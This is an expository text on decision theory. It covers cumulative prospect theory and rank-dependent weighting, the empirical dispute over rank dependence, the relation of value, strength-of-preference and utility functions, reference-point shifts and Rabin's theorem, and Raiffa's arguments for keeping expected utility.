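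Kahneman and Tversky knew of this problem in 1979. They assumed that people notice and discard dominated options before evaluating the rest. This stops people from choosing a dominated option over the one that dominates it, but it can make their preferences intransitive. If the example also includes a sure $18, with a value of about 12.7, the chooser prefers the divided prospect to the $18, the $18 to the undivided prospect, and the undivided prospect to the divided one, because the dominance is obvious when the two are compared directly. This cycle exposes the chooser to a money pump.

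With many outcomes, the formula can value a lottery far above its highest payoff. *A Defense of Prospect Theory in Bernheim & Sprenger's Experiment* (Abdellaoui, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes a lottery with a 1 per cent chance of nothing and 99 other outcomes, each with a 1 per cent chance and each paying slightly more than 1. Each of the 99 gets a weight of about 0.055, so their weights add up to more than 5. The formula values the lottery the same as a sure 6.9, even though the lottery always pays less than 1.001.

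### Rank dependence

The economist John Quiggin found the remedy in 1982, and David Schmeidler independently found a counterpart for events without known probabilities. Their idea was to apply w to cumulative probabilities, meaning the chance of doing at least as well as a given outcome. The decision weight of a gain is then

w(chance of that gain or better) − w(chance of something strictly better).

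An outcome's weight now depends on its rank as well as its probability. For example, an outcome with a 5 per cent chance has a weight of 0.132 if it is the best in the prospect, but only 0.055 if the prospect also offers a 5 per cent chance of something better.

Bernheim and Sprenger (2020), in *On the Empirical Validity of Cumulative Prospect Theory*, explain the rule as a way of building up a prospect in steps. Suppose the payoffs are X, Y and Z, from best to worst, with probabilities p, q and the remainder. The prospect pays Z for certain, adds the step from Z to Y with probability p + q, and adds the step from Y to X with probability p. Applying w to the probability of each step gives

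v(Z) + w(p + q)[v(Y) − v(Z)] + w(p)[v(X) − v(Y)].

Improving any payoff always raises this total, so a dominated prospect can never be valued above the one that dominates it. In the earlier example, the divided and undivided prospects have the same total weight of 0.186, but part of the divided prospect's weight falls on $99 instead of $100, so its value is slightly lower, at 10.69 against 10.72.

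Tversky and Kahneman adopted rank dependence in 1992 and called the result cumulative prospect theory. They calculated the weights of gains from the best outcome down and the weights of losses from the worst outcome up, with a separate function for each. The weights add up to 1 if a prospect has only gains or only losses, but may not if it has both. In Li and Feldman's coin toss, the $200 win has a weight of 0.421 and the $100 loss a weight of 0.454, which lowers the value of the bet from −11.8 to about −14.2.

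The gamble in Problem 1 shows the calculation for three outcomes:

1. Rank the outcomes from best to worst: 2,500 (33 per cent), 2,400 (66 per cent) and 0 (1 per cent).
2. Add up the chances from the top. The chance of 2,500 is 0.33, the chance of at least 2,400 is 0.99, and the chance of at least 0 is 1.
3. Apply the weighting function for gains: w(0.33) = 0.334, w(0.99) = 0.912 and w(1) = 1.
4. Subtract to find the decision weights. They are 0.334 for 2,500, 0.912 − 0.334 = 0.577 for 2,400 (allowing for rounding), and 1 − 0.912 = 0.088 for 0.
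5. Multiply by the values and add. With v(2,500) ≈ 977.7 and v(2,400) ≈ 943.2, the gamble is worth 326.8 + 544.5 + 0 ≈ 871.

The sure 2,400 is worth 943, more than the gamble, so the theory predicts the majority choice. The 1 per cent chance of nothing gets a weight almost nine times its probability, which leaves less weight for the other two outcomes. In Problem 2, the 2,500 option is worth 326.8 and the 2,400 option is worth 0.339 × 943.2 ≈ 320, so the predicted preference reverses, as the respondents' preference did.

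The result does not depend closely on the shape of the value function. If v(2,500) = 1 and v(2,400) = x, these weights produce both majority choices for any x between about 0.79 and 0.98. Under expected utility theory, the same two choices would require x to be both above and below 33/34.

Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged that the repaired version cannot explain why people sometimes choose dominated options when the dominance is hard to see. The cumulative theory is thus closer to a normative theory than the 1979 version in one respect, but less complete as a description. Whether this kind of weighting could itself be rational is a further question, worth asking only once the weights respect dominance.

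### Does rank really matter?

Most later work on prospect theory uses the cumulative version. *Probabilistic Risk Sensitivity and Loss Aversion in Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2026) lists rank dependence, reference points and loss aversion among the features that set the theory apart from expected utility. But Bernheim and Sprenger point out that researchers had rarely tested rank dependence directly. Most experiments use gambles with two outcomes, where the effect of rank is hard to separate from the curvature of v.

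Their own test uses a lottery that pays X with a 40 per cent chance, $24 with a 30 per cent chance and $18 with a 30 per cent chance. They raise the $24 to $29 and ask how far the $18 can fall before the change stops being worthwhile. The size of that fall reflects the weight on $24 relative to the weight on $18. It should be the same whatever X is if rank is irrelevant, but if rank matters it should change abruptly when X passes $24, because $24 then drops from the best outcome to the second best. If v is treated as linear over such small amounts, the 1992 weights imply that people would give up about $3.40 of the $18 when X is $21 but only about $1.80 when X is $32.

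The actual averages were $4.32 and $4.34. Across the three sets of probabilities in the experiment, the estimated change in weight ranged from −3 to +3 per cent, and Bernheim and Sprenger could rule out changes above 7 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Standard versions of cumulative prospect theory had predicted changes of 22 to 46 per cent. The same subjects still weighted probabilities nonlinearly. When Bernheim and Sprenger varied the probabilities and kept the ranks fixed, the estimated weighting function was about 19 per cent flatter between 0.4 and 0.7 than between 0.7 and 0.9.

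In another experiment, Bernheim and Sprenger split one outcome of a lottery into two nearly equal ones. The separate weighting used in the 1979 approach predicts that the split will make the lottery more attractive, and cumulative weighting predicts almost no change. People valued the split lottery less, which counts against both approaches. Bernheim and Sprenger suggested that people weight probabilities without regard to rank and also dislike lotteries with many outcomes, which are harder to understand.

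Abdellaoui and colleagues replied that the experiment had not measured preferences. Each subject in the main experiment answered 980 questions, most of them about nearly identical lotteries, for a small chance of gaining or losing a few dollars. Subjects could save effort by ignoring X, which was the same in both lotteries and always appeared in the left-hand column, and anyone who ignores X will show no effect of rank. They cited two earlier studies that were designed to avoid this shortcut and had found rank dependence, one by Elke Weber and Britt Kirsner in 1997 and the other by Enrico Diecidue, Peter Wakker and Marcel Zeelenberg in 2007. The 2007 study also found that some weights changed when the ranks had not, which the cumulative theory cannot explain. Abdellaoui and colleagues found two other studies that agreed with Bernheim and Sprenger that people dislike many outcomes, and seven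 that found the opposite.

Bernheim, Royer and Sprenger (2022), in *Robustness of Rank Independence in Risky Choice*, tried to meet these objections with seven new versions of the experiment and 697 online subjects. They displayed the lotteries visually and had subjects practise drawing from them. In six of the versions, subjects made 9 decisions instead of hundreds of component choices. Some questions changed X by a dollar between the two lotteries so that subjects could not cancel it, and their answers reflected the difference. The new experiment also included lotteries with X at the bottom. Scaled to the $5 improvement, the 1992 weights imply that people would give up roughly $10 with X at the bottom, $3.40 with X in the middle and $1.80 with X at the top. Across all seven versions, subjects gave up an average of $4.47, $4.34 and $4.39 respectively.

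Peter Wakker was not persuaded, and argues in *A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger's (2020) tests of rank dependence* (2023) that the difference between the options, not the size of the payoffs, motivates people to choose carefully. Five of the seven new versions kept the $5 improvement, including three that multiplied the payoffs. Only one real-money version raised it, to $20. The results of that version hint at an effect of rank, slightly more than two standard errors from zero, but in the opposite direction to the 1992 formula. People gave more weight to the second payoff when it ranked in the middle than when it ranked top. Wakker notes that several earlier studies had found the same reversal, though one result among seven versions could be chance. Another version raised the improvement to $80 with imaginary money, and there was no effect. People who accept the imaginary choices of 1979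 as evidence cannot easily dismiss that result.

Bernheim and Sprenger replied in 2023. In *A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger (2023)*, Wakker (2024) still maintains that subjects relied on shortcuts. He concedes that his earlier paper missed that the evidence for unequal weighting of probabilities did not depend on some curve-fitting he considers invalid. He also accepts that the combined results probably violate the cumulative theory, as he says many older results do. He would still keep the theory, arguing that it remains the best available description and that Bernheim and Sprenger have no workable replacement. Weighting without ranks brings back the absurd valuations of lotteries with many outcomes, and assuming that people dislike complexity does not remove them.

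The dispute mostly doesn't affect how single chances are weighted. The 1979 and 1992 theories agree about a prospect with one prize, so Problems 3, 4, 7 and 8 do not depend on how the weights treat rank. It remains uncertain how to combine weights when a prospect has several different payoffs, and this affects estimates of the value function too. Abdellaoui and colleagues point out that gambles with a single prize cannot separate v from w, because raising both functions to the same power leaves every choice between such gambles unchanged. A researcher could therefore fit the same answers with a straight value function or a curved one by adjusting the weights. To tell the two apart, researchers need gambles with at least two different non-zero payoffs, where the estimated curvature of v depends on the rule they use for the weights.

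## Value and utility: when the two functions coincide and when they cannot

A person's value function, measured exactly, could also serve as their utility function if the reference point never moved, but a value function with the shape Kahneman and Tversky described cannot be a utility function for wealth if the reference point moves. Decision analysts often use "value function" for a different function from either of these, a riskless measure of how much better one outcome is than another. Calling that measure a "strength-of-preference function" avoids the confusion.

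### Strength of preference and attitude to risk

*Relative Risk Aversion* (Dyer and Sarin, 1981) introduces the third function with an example about oranges. Someone is indifferent between three oranges for certain and an even chance of eight oranges or none. The gamble offers four oranges on average, so economists would call this person risk averse. But perhaps going from no oranges to three matters to the person exactly as much as going from three to eight. If so, a declining appetite for oranges explains the indifference without any separate effect of risk.

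The strength-of-preference function s is defined so that s(w) − s(x) is greater than s(y) − s(z) exactly when the person prefers w to x more strongly than they prefer y to z. These comparisons involve no probabilities. They determine s up to its origin and unit, just as choices between lotteries determine u. The two functions must rank outcomes in the same order, but they can curve differently.

Measuring s is harder than defining it. Choices between lotteries reveal s only if risk itself has no effect on the person, which is the question in dispute. An analyst can ask how much the person would pay for each improvement, but this introduces money as a second consideration, so the answers are reliable only if the importance of money does not depend on the outcome the person already has. The analyst can also ask directly which improvement is larger. Dyer and Sarin accept that no observed choice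 can verify the answers, so an economist who accepts only choices as evidence has a reason not to use s.

David Bell and Howard Raiffa used the distinction between value and utility to ask where a person's caution comes from. In *Marginal Value and Intrinsic Risk Aversion* (1988), a decision maker is indifferent between $1,500 for certain and an even chance of $5,000 or nothing, even though the gamble pays $1,000 more on average. The person may feel that the first $2,500 is worth far more than the second, and may also be nervous about the gamble.

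Dyer and Sarin's method divides the $1,000 gap between diminishing strength of preference and dislike of risk. Suppose the person says that going from nothing to $2,000 matters as much as going from $2,000 to $5,000. Someone with these feelings and no dislike of risk as such would value the gamble at $2,000, so each factor accounts for $500 of the gap. If the halfway point in strength of preference were $1,250 instead of $2,000, the same person would be risk seeking relative to strength of preference, despite looking risk averse to an economist.

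In general, u(x) = f(s(x)) for some increasing function f, which expresses the person's attitude to risk itself. If the functions are smooth, differentiating twice gives

−u″(x)/u′(x) = −s″(x)/s′(x) + s′(x) · [−f″(s)/f′(s)].

The left side is the usual measure of risk aversion. The first term on the right measures how quickly strength of preference diminishes, and the second is the contribution of f. If f is a straight line, the second term is zero and u is the same function as s, except for its origin and unit.

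Some theorists have argued that f should be linear. John Harsanyi held that preferences between lotteries should depend only on how strongly a person prefers the outcomes. Sarin showed that this requires a condition that the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms do not imply: the way a person ranks differences between outcomes in one state of the world must not depend on what the outcomes have in common in other states. Bell and Raiffa argued for a weaker requirement, that a rational person's f should be linear or exponential. Experimenters later measured both functions in 29 cases and found them to be the same in only three.

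Prospect theory's v is another separate function. Like u, it is inferred from choices between gambles, but researchers measure outcomes from a reference point and allow for decision weights. These weights can account for some of a person's attitude to risk. For example, someone with a linear value function who gives an even chance of winning a weight of 0.42 will still prefer a sure gain to an even chance of double the amount or nothing. One might therefore read whatever curvature remains in v as strength of preference, especially since Tversky and Kahneman explained the curve by diminishing sensitivity.

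Dyer and Sarin made a similar conjecture, that s is S-shaped around the status quo while the attitude to risk stays constant. People would then gamble over losses because of how they feel about the amounts. If so, riskless choices should show the same reversal between gains and losses. Chung, Glimcher and Tymula (2019), in *An Experimental Comparison of Risky and Riskless Choice*, looked for the reversal in experiments with real incentives and did not find it in riskless choices. This is evidence against treating v as a measure of strength of preference, at least for losses.

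None of the three functions measures pleasure or suffering. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, distinguish decision utility, the weight an outcome has in a decision, from experienced utility, how good or bad the outcome feels. Both u and v are decision utilities, because the evidence for them consists of choices. A person whose v gives a $100 loss twice the weight of a $100 gain will not necessarily feel the loss twice as intensely. People can report experienced utility at the time or in retrospect, but Kahneman and colleagues note that psychologists have documented systematic errors in retrospective reports, which can lead people to prefer dominated options. So even a person's own account of their experience is not always a reliable source for the numbers that should guide a choice.

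### A fixed reference point

Take prospect theory without decision weights, so that the value of each outcome counts in proportion to its probability. Suppose also that a person's reference point is a level of wealth r that never changes. A gain or loss of x leads to final wealth r + x, so we can define

u(r + x) = v(x).

The value of a prospect, p₁v(x₁) + … + pₙv(xₙ), then equals p₁u(r + x₁) + … + pₙu(r + xₙ), which is its expected utility. The person satisfies all four axioms and the final-wealth convention.

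With r = $50,000 and the 1992 estimates, someone who maximises the expected value of this u refuses Li and Feldman's coin toss, as a loss-averse person does. The utility function has a kink at $50,000 and is convex below it, but the axioms do not restrict its shape. Loss aversion therefore does not by itself violate expected utility theory, as Cox and Sadiraj (2001) point out in *Risk Aversion and Expected Utility Theory*. Nonlinear decision weights would break the equivalence, because no utility function fits the Allais choices.

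### A moving reference point

Now suppose that the person's wealth changes and the reference point moves with it, while v keeps its shape. The value of final wealth W is v(W − r), which depends on r. If the person's preferences over prospects of final wealth are to stay the same for every r, then v(W − r) and v(W) must be utility functions for the same preferences. They can differ only in origin and unit, so

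v(W − r) = a(r)v(W) + b(r), with a(r) > 0, for all W and r.

Very few continuous, increasing functions satisfy this condition. The proof takes four steps.

1. Set W = r. Since v(0) = 0, this gives b(r) = −a(r)v(r). Writing x for W − r and g(r) for 1/a(r) turns the condition into v(x + r) = v(r) + g(r)v(x).
2. Swapping x and r gives v(x + r) = v(x) + g(x)v(r). The two right-hand sides are equal, so v(x)[g(r) − 1] = v(r)[g(x) − 1]. It follows that [g(x) − 1]/v(x) is the same number for every x except 0. Call it k, so that g(x) = 1 + kv(x).
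3. If k = 0, then v(x + r) = v(x) + v(r). The only continuous, increasing functions with this property are straight lines, v(x) = cx with c positive.
4. If k is not 0, substituting v(x) = [g(x) − 1]/k into step 1 gives g(x + r) = g(x)g(r). The only continuous solutions are exponentials, g(x) = eᶜˣ, so v(x) = (eᶜˣ − 1)/k, where c and k have the same sign.

*Special Conditions on Risk Attitudes* shows that a constant risk attitude, which decision analysts call the delta property, determines the utility function except for a single parameter. The result does not require the function to be differentiable, and this generality is needed here because a loss-averse value function has no derivative at its kink. The statistician Johann Pfanzagl published a result of this kind in 1959.

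Linear and exponential functions have no kink, and an exponential is either concave everywhere or convex everywhere. A value function that is kinked or S-shaped at the reference point therefore fails the condition. In the kinked case, v(W − r) has its kink at W = r, whereas a(r)v(W) + b(r) has its kink at W = 0.

Suppose gains count at face value and losses count 2.25 times as much. A person with $50,000 is offered an even bet to win $200 or lose $100. If the reference point is $50,000, the bet is worth 0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 225 = −12.5, so the person refuses. But if the last $100 arrived recently and still feels like a gain, the reference point is $49,900. The choice is then between a sure gain of $100, worth 100, and an even chance of $300 or nothing, worth 150, so the person accepts. The possible levels of final wealth are the same in both cases. Respondents to the $300/$500 pair reversed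 their choices in a similar way.

The reference point can also change when wealth does not. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu (2017) found that different people use different reference points. The most common were the status quo and a security level, which is the highest amount a person can guarantee by choosing among the options. Another 20 per cent of subjects used a reference point based on expectations. A security level depends on which options are available, so the value of a prospect can change when the alternative to it changes.

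This can make preferences intransitive. Suppose someone uses the security level as a reference point, counts losses double and otherwise values money at face value. Option A is $10 for certain, B is an even chance of $24 or nothing, and C is a 95 per cent chance of $12.

- Between A and B, the security level is $10. B offers an even chance of gaining 14 or losing 10, which is worth 7 − 10 = −3, so the person chooses A.
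- Between B and C, the security level is zero. B is worth 12 and C is worth 11.4, so the person chooses B.
- Between A and C, the security level is $10 again. C is worth 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 20 = 0.9, so the person chooses C.

No utility function can represent this cycle, because it would have to rank A above B, B above C and C above A.

### Rabin's theorem

Exponential value functions pass the test of a moving reference point, but they have the problem of making a person equally cautious about a given bet at every level of wealth. A person with such a function who is just cautious enough to refuse an even bet to lose $100 or gain $110 would also refuse any even bet to lose about $763 or more, however large the prize. In *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000), the economist Matthew Rabin showed that the problem extends to every concave utility function for wealth. If people with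 such a function refuse the $100/$110 bet at every wealth level, they must also refuse an even bet to lose $1,000, whatever the possible gain.

The argument needs only the refusals and the fact that each extra dollar adds no more utility than the one before.

1. Let D be the utility that the person would lose by becoming $100 poorer. Refusing the bet means that a gain of $110 adds at most D.
2. Because u is concave, the last $100 of that gain adds at most 100/110 of D. So if the person were $110 richer, losing $100 would cost at most 10/11 of D.
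3. The person would refuse the bet at that wealth too, so the next $110 adds at most 10/11 of D. The $110 after that adds at most (10/11)² of D, and so on. These amounts shrink so quickly that even an infinite series of them adds up to only 11D, and no prize can add more than that.
4. In the other direction, the cost of losing $100 grows by at least a tenth each time the person becomes $110 poorer. A loss of $1,000 contains nine separate stretches of $100 that start $110 apart. Together they cost at least (1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + … + 1.1⁸)D, or about 13.6D.
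5. The loss costs at least 13.6D and the gain adds at most 11D, so the person refuses.

Cox and Sadiraj give a similar proof in *Small- and Large-Stakes Risk Aversion*, using marginal utilities to establish the refusal for losses of $1,680 or more.

The conclusion is almost as absurd without the strong assumption that a person refuses the small bet at every wealth level. In a calculation by Rabin that Cox and Sadiraj reproduce, the person refuses the small bet only at wealth levels up to $300,000. If this person has $290,000, they would still refuse an even chance of losing $20,000 or gaining $160 billion. The theorem does not apply to people who accept small bets, as most of the public did in one of Chapman and colleagues' samples.

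Someone with the 1992 value function, who measures outcomes from current wealth, avoids the absurdity. This person refuses the $100/$110 bet at any wealth level but accepts an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning more than about $2,513. The caution about small bets comes from the kink at current wealth. Because the kink moves when wealth changes, the caution does not build up across wealth levels as curvature does in Rabin's proof. Rabin and the economist Richard Thaler concluded that any theory that replaced expected utility as a description of choice should include loss aversion.

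An experiment with 77 students in Rotterdam tested whether the reference point explains the refusals. Of the students, 88 per cent refused an even bet to gain €11 or lose €10. They might have refused because they underweighted the chance of winning, so the experimenters measured the probability of winning at which each student would weight the gain and the loss equally, according to a rank-dependent theory without a reference point. The average was 0.63, yet 74 per cent of the students still refused the bet at these better odds. When the experimenters allowed separate weights for gains and losses, as cumulative prospect theory does, the average probability was 0.52 and 87 per cent refused.

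The experimenters then offered the same final amounts in two ways. In one version, students first received a payment and could then gain €11 or lose €10, and 78 per cent refused the bet. In the other, they chose between a sure €10 and a chance of €21, and 62 per cent took the sure sum. The experimenters concluded that loss aversion is the only cause of the behaviour Rabin described. There is good evidence that it plays a role, but the share of students choosing the safe option differed by only 16 percentage points between the versions (p = 0.04). Loss aversion also cannot easily explain why 62 per cent were cautious when the choice involved only gains. The experimenters attribute this to the low weight people give to the better of two gains.

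### Utility of income and its costs

Rabin's proof relies on the axioms and on the convention that outcomes are levels of final wealth. Rubinstein (2006), in *Dilemmas of an Economic Theorist*, replies that the axioms do not require this convention. If outcomes are changes in wealth instead, the person can refuse the small bet at every wealth level without having to refuse the large one.

Cox and Sadiraj make the same reply with an example. Let the utility of a change y be y⁰·⁹ if y is at least $1, and 0.1 + 0.9y otherwise. Someone with this utility of income would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, and would want a gain of about $149 to accept. The same person would accept an even chance of losing $1,680 if the gain was at least $3,412. The function is smooth and concave, so the example doesn't depend on loss aversion. They add that economists already use utility of income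 widely in auction theory.

They also show that loss aversion cannot protect a theory from every argument like Rabin's. Suppose that someone prefers a sure gain of x dollars to an even chance of x − 100 or x + 110, for every x above 100. If the utility of gains is concave, this person must also prefer a sure $6,000 to an even chance of $4,000 or any prize, however large. Every outcome is a gain, so loss aversion is irrelevant. Replacing x − 100 with x − 75 gives the same result in cumulative prospect theory.

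Cox and Sadiraj leave open whether anyone has such preferences. A person described by the 1992 formulas does not have them, because the value function is almost straight far above the reference point, so this person would accept the bet with x − 75 once x was large. The example therefore does not refute prospect theory, but it shows that expected utility is not the only theory that leads to such absurd conclusions.

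If the reply succeeds, prospect theory without decision weights is a form of expected utility theory. Changes in wealth are the outcomes, v is the utility function, and a person's choices from any one reference point satisfy the axioms. But this reconciliation has two drawbacks.

If utility depends only on income, wealth no longer affects a person's choices. Someone would put the same amount into a risky investment whether they had $10,000 or $10 million. Cox and Sadiraj call this implausible and note that prospect theory has the same implication. They propose a utility function that takes initial wealth and income as separate arguments instead of adding them together, so that attitudes to risk can vary with wealth.

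The second problem is inconsistency over time. In *Comments on the Risk and Time Preferences in Economics*, Rubinstein imagines someone who, when holding $1,000, refuses an even bet to lose $10 or gain $11. Starting from nothing, the same person prefers an even chance of $990 or $1,011 to a certain $1,000, perhaps because the amounts are so similar that the risk seems unimportant. Rubinstein then supposes that the person receives the $1,000 first and gets a last chance to cancel the bet. The two preferences imply opposite choices, and the theory needs a further assumption to decide between them.

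A trader could profit from someone whose preferences change with the reference point. Suppose a person who has been promised $1,000 pays 10 cents to exchange it for an even chance of $990 or $1,011. Once the $1,000 arrives, the person faces an even chance of losing $10 or gaining $11. That bet looks bad from the new reference point, so the person pays another 10 cents to cancel it. The person ends up with a certain $999.80 instead of the original $1,000.

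Each trade was consistent with the axioms, given the person's reference point at the time. The loss arose because the reference point changed between trades. Rubinstein acknowledges that abandoning final wealth makes money pumps possible, and Cox and Sadiraj set the problem aside because their aim was to answer Rabin. Rubinstein's wider defence is that any set of assumptions about choice has absurd consequences in some cases. In one of his examples, ordinary-looking assumptions about impatience lead a man to give up an apple a day for life, starting on day 18, in return for a single apple now.

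That defence is reasonable for a descriptive model, which can be useful without holding everywhere. It helps less if v is meant to guide decisions, because the person in the example paid twice and ended up worse off. Someone who foresaw both trades could avoid the loss by judging them together from a single reference point. Doing this in every decision would mean adopting a fixed reference point, which would make v an ordinary utility function for final wealth, subject to Rabin's argument wherever it is concave.

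## Raiffa's proposal: keep expected utility, describe outcomes more fully, and question the chooser

Howard Raiffa's answer to prospect theory concerned how to give advice, such as telling someone to judge every trade from a single reference point. He presented it in August 1984 at a conference in Sopron, Hungary, and it appeared as "Back from Prospect Theory to Utility Theory" in *Plural Rationality and Interactive Decision Processes* (Grauer, Thompson and Wierzbicki, 1985). Raiffa wanted to keep expected utility as the standard for a good decision. He proposed that analysts describe outcomes more fully when people care about more than money, and question people whose choices still break the axioms.

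### Four responses to people who deviate

Raiffa accepted that prospect theory describes people well. He had repeated many of Kahneman and Tversky's experiments with his own students and found similar departures from expected utility, some of them larger. He was frustrated that even intelligent people who know and admire expected utility theory do not always follow it. He listed four options for someone who wants to help people choose better: abandon the theory, modify it, apply it in a more sophisticated way, or give therapy to the people who deviate from it.

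Plenty of researchers were already happy to abandon or modify the theory, so Raiffa concentrated on sophistication and therapy, and he was open about his bias. In the 1950s he had used Allais's counterexamples to argue that if people naturally chose in line with the theory, nobody would need to teach them to. That explains why the theory might be worth teaching but not why it is right, since the same argument could be used to defend any standard that people fail to meet.

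Applying the theory in a more sophisticated way mostly means counting things other than money as part of an outcome. Some people who heard Raiffa's ideas objected that this modified the theory and came close to abandoning it. Raiffa thought the objection went too far, and the axioms support his view because they do not specify what an outcome is. Grauer and colleagues were sympathetic, since abandoning such a developed theory would waste a great deal of intellectual work, but they thought it would have to be abandoned if the attempts to extend it turned out to be empty.

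Raiffa would not extend the theory to fit every departure from it. A gambler who bets more because the dice are "running hot", or who stops because the law of averages supposedly makes a loss due, has made a mistake. People also make a mistake when they think two events are more likely to happen together than one of them is to happen at all (the conjunction fallacy), or when they confuse the probability of A given B with the probability of B given A. Teachers fail students for such answers rather than change probability theory to fit them.

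Raiffa was less sure about some odd preferences. An imaginary Mrs Smith prefers A to C and B to C, but cannot decide between A and B and therefore takes C. A Mr Henry would rather choose from two options than from the same two and a third. Both preferences seem irrational if only the options count. But deciding takes effort, and Mr Henry may fear that he will later change his mind. An analyst who includes this effort and fear in the outcomes can make sense of both preferences. Raiffa asked how far an analyst should go in including such things, and he spent most of his paper working through Kahneman and Tversky's problems to find out.

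### Orange and green balls

In Problem 1, most respondents chose a certain 2,400 over a gamble that would pay 2,500 or 2,400 but had a 1 per cent chance of paying nothing. Problem 2 removes a 66 per cent chance of 2,400 from both options, and there most chose the chance of 2,500. Raiffa restated the amounts in dollars and began with questions meant only to slow the chooser down.

Raiffa suspected that people take the sure sum because certainty is attractive and $2,500 looks practically the same as $2,400. So he would ask whether they would still take it if the top prize rose to $2,600, $2,700 and eventually $4,800, or if the prize were $2,400 plus a $100 gift certificate, which makes the difference harder to overlook. He would also ask whether they would still refuse the gamble if the chance of getting nothing fell to one in a thousand or one in ten thousand. These questions don't imply that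 the sure sum is the wrong choice. His main argument uses an urn.

1. The urn contains 100 balls, 66 green and 34 orange, and each is worth $2,400. Drawing a ball is the same as taking the sure sum.
2. The chooser may relabel the orange balls, so that 33 of them gain $100 and one becomes worth nothing. Accepting turns the urn into the gamble in Problem 1.
3. Raiffa asks whether the decision to relabel should depend on how many green balls there are. If it should not, the chooser can ignore them and think only about the 34 orange balls.
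4. He then makes the green balls worth nothing. The urn now offers a 34 per cent chance of $2,400, and the same relabelling changes this to a 33 per cent chance of $2,500. This is Problem 2.
5. Anyone who agreed that the green balls are irrelevant should therefore relabel in both problems or in neither.

The urn illustrates the independence axiom, with the green balls representing the part that the two options have in common. It supports giving the same answer both times, whichever answer that is.

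The statistician Leonard Savage had corrected himself with a similar device. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, describe how Allais gave Savage two problems over lunch at a Paris conference in May 1952. Savage preferred $500,000 for certain to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. But he also preferred a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000 to an 11 per cent chance of $500,000, which broke an axiom of the theory he had come to present. He later imagined each problem as a lottery with 100 tickets. Tickets 12 to 100 paid the same whichever option he took, so he considered only the first 11. Both problems then became a choice between a certain $500,000 and ten chances in eleven of winning $2,500,000. He preferred the certain $500,000, so he reversed his second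 choice and wrote that he seemed to have corrected an error.

### The price of regret

Raiffa offered regret as one reason the green balls might matter after all. Someone who gambles in Problem 1 and wins nothing knows that the other option would have paid $2,400. In Problem 2 the other option would probably have paid nothing either, so there is less to regret.

To test this, he imagined painting a stripe on the orange ball that becomes worthless. In Problem 2, a person who draws the striped ball now learns that refusing to relabel would have won $2,400. The test is whether this person feels the same regret as in Problem 1. As Raiffa acknowledged, a respondent could object that the original Problem 2 had no coloured balls, so a loser would be unhappy but would not feel regret. This is a weakness in the urn version, because the colours give the chooser information that the original problem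 does not.

In their 1988 chapter, Bell and colleagues met the same difficulty in a medical example. An imaginary Ms Jones must choose between two treatments for lung cancer, A and B. The analyst represents them with 100 balls, each labelled with a result for A and a result for B, and discards the 78 on which the two results are the same. On the other 22, A leads to 10 deaths during treatment and 12 survivals beyond five years, while B leads to one death in the first year and 21 between the first and fifth years. The analyst then simplifies the choice by making A slightly worse and B slightly better, and asks whether Jones would exchange certain death between the first and fifth years for an even chance of dying during treatment or living beyond five years. If so, she should choose A. But Jones asks whether she would be told the other result on her ball, since knowing what she could have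 had might affect her. A real patient would not normally find out how the other treatment would have gone, so using the balls may add a regret that the original decision lacks.

Raiffa agreed that people may reasonably take future regret into account, but he thought they usually overdo it. His remedy was to put a price on it. Suppose a person would find losing $50 without regret as bad as ending up with nothing and regretting the gamble. The regret is then worth $50 if it arises. In Problem 1 it arises with probability 0.01, so insurance against it has a fair price of

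0.01 × $50 = $0.50.

Raiffa imagined that the person might pay $1 or even $2.

Such small sums cannot justify the majority's choice for a person who is otherwise neutral about risk. The gamble has an expected value of

0.33 × $2,500 + 0.66 × $2,400 = $2,409,

which is $9 more than the sure sum. Deducting 50 cents for regret leaves $2,408.50. For the sure $2,400 to be better, the regret must be worth more than $900 if it arises, 18 times as much as in Raiffa's example. A cautious person needs less, but not much less. Someone with $50,000 and logarithmic utility should still gamble unless the regret is worth about $795.

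A still more cautious person might refuse the gamble even without regret, but would then have to choose the $2,400 option in Problem 2 as well. Regret can explain both majority choices only for a person who would just barely gamble without it. On the scale where nothing has a utility of 0 and $2,500 a utility of 1, let x be the utility of $2,400. The majority choice in Problem 2 requires x to be less than 33/34, or about 0.9706. If regret in Problem 1 lowers utility by 0.02, as losing $50 does for a risk-neutral person, the sure sum is better there only if 0.33 − 0.34x is less than 0.0002, so x must be more than 0.97. Few people's utilities for $2,400 are likely to fall between 0.97 and 0.9706, so regret can account for the majority's answers only if it is usually far stronger than Raiffa supposed.

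The calculation also assumes part of what is in dispute, because Raiffa multiplied the $50 by its probability, as expected utility theory requires. In the 1992 version of prospect theory, the 1 per cent chance of nothing has a decision weight of about 0.088, so the same regret would reduce the gamble's worth by roughly $4.40 if value were proportional to money. With those weights, the sure sum is better even without regret. The 50-cent figure will impress people who agree that a 1 per cent chance should count for 1 per cent but have not thought about how little their regret then matters. It gives other people no reason to change their weights.

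Regret also reduces a gamble's value more when it is more likely. Bell and colleagues describe a woman whose earlier answers imply that she should prefer an even chance of $10,000 or nothing to a certain $2,000. She says she would take the $2,000, because she would feel terrible if she gambled and won nothing. At even odds, regret worth $50 reduces the gamble's value by $25, not 50 cents. But they add that she should also count her delight if she wins, and her mixed feelings if she takes the $2,000 and gives up a gamble worth $5,000 on average. Through this process, which they call "therapy through analysis", she may discover that the regret seemed large only because she had not examined it.

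### A choice in two stages

Raiffa makes little use of regret in discussing the next pair of problems. In Problem 3, most respondents preferred a certain 3,000 to an 80 per cent chance of 4,000, but in Problem 4, where both chances are a quarter as large, most preferred a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of 3,000.

Raiffa redrew Problem 4 as a decision tree, a diagram of chances and choices in the order they occur. The game ends at once with nothing three times in four. Otherwise the player chooses between $3,000 for certain and an 80 per cent chance of $4,000. The final probabilities are the same as in Problem 4, so Raiffa asked whether people would pay anything to play one version instead of the other, and hoped they would agree that both are equally good. A player who reaches the choice faces Problem 3, where most people take the $3,000. Raiffa asked why people who would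 take it then should not announce now that they will. Anyone who does so has chosen the 25 per cent chance of $3,000 in Problem 4.

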